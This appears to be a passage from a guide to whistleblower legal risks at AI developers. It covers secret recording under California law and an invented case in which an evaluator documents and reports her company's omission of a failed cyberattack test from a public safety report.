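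Four of the six stayed anonymous at first. In July 2026 two of them, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, came forward and alleged retaliation. In a letter to Meta, Grassley (2026) called the group's disclosures to Congress lawful. No court is known to have ruled on how the researchers obtained the documents.

### Bulk copying, secret recordings and publication

Copying whole folders is among the riskiest things an employee can do, as General Dynamics' case against Mary Cafasso showed. The employee may have to defend herself against a lawsuit before anyone considers her warning.

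Secretly recording a call can be a crime. Section 632 of the California Penal Code prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. A first offence carries a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in jail. Each person recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation, or three times their losses if that is more. California's civil courts generally exclude such recordings, so an employee who takes these risks may still be unable to play the recording for a jury. An exception covers people gathering evidence of certain crimes against them, such as extortion, but not evidence that a company misled the public.

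New York and federal law generally require consent from only one participant, who can be the person recording. But in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to calls with California clients that a firm's staff had recorded in Georgia. An engineer in New York therefore shouldn't assume that she can record her manager in San Francisco. Using a personal app that records a meeting to transcribe it raises the same problem, but taking written notes doesn't.

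Publishing confidential material is risky because most of the legal protections don't cover it. Publication also can't be undone if a document turns out to describe how to defeat a safeguard, whereas a regulator can return the document.

### An invented example

Lena is an evaluator at a large AI developer in San Francisco. She tests whether new models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. On 3 March 2026 her manager, Daniel, writes in the team's chat that the public safety report, due on 20 March, will omit a test the model failed. The company runs the chat and deletes messages after a week, so his message will be gone on 10 March.

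SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, when they release a new frontier model. Leaving out the test might break that rule or make the report misleading, but it might also be reasonable if the test was faulty.

Lena doesn't copy the chat. That evening she writes a memo at home:

> I am writing this at 8.40 p.m. on Tuesday 3 March 2026. At about 2.15 p.m. today Daniel wrote in our team chat that the test I ran on 26 February would be left out of the public safety report. Ana and Tom were also in the chat. As I remember it, he wrote, "We're not putting that one in." The chat deletes messages after seven days. The model failed the test, and the details are in the team's results log under 26 February. Ana told me afterwards that the communications team had asked for the change. I don't know whether that is true. I replied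 in the chat that I thought the report should mention the test. Nobody had answered by 6 p.m.

An investigator could use the memo to find the log and question three witnesses, but a competitor would learn almost nothing about the model from it. The memo still carries some risk because the test result is confidential.

On Wednesday Lena and a lawyer she found through AIWI discuss whether she should photograph Daniel's message. The message is short, relevant and about to disappear, so her case for copying it would be unusually good, but the company could still dismiss her for doing so. The lawyer suggests that she first try to get the same information into a record that will last.

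On Thursday Lena emails Daniel to ask whether she has understood the decision correctly, and says that leaving out the test may breach SB 53. He replies that the test had a software bug and that the team will run it again after the launch. The company's email system now holds the decision and his reason for it. She adds a dated entry to her memo, where she records his explanation and writes that she had not noticed a bug. She then reports the matter to the compliance team as a possible violation of law.

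On Friday, compliance acknowledges Lena's report in a letter to her home but won't say whether it will save the chat. Her lawyer sends a preservation demand that afternoon, four days before Daniel's message expires. In it, the lawyer asks the company to keep the chat, the results log and all drafts of the safety report, and says that Lena is considering reporting to the Attorney General. The company now knows that she has a lawyer. It could argue that she has no claim yet, but it would struggle to say later that it had not foreseen an investigation.

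The safety report appears on 20 March without the test. Lena and her lawyer write to the Attorney General, enclosing her memo, a list of the records and the letter from compliance. She sends no test data, because the Attorney General can demand the log and the chat from the company.

Even if the log shows that Daniel was right about the bug, Lena's report would be protected as long as she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation when she made it. If he was right, the email she prompted him to write would be good evidence that the company left out the test in good faith.
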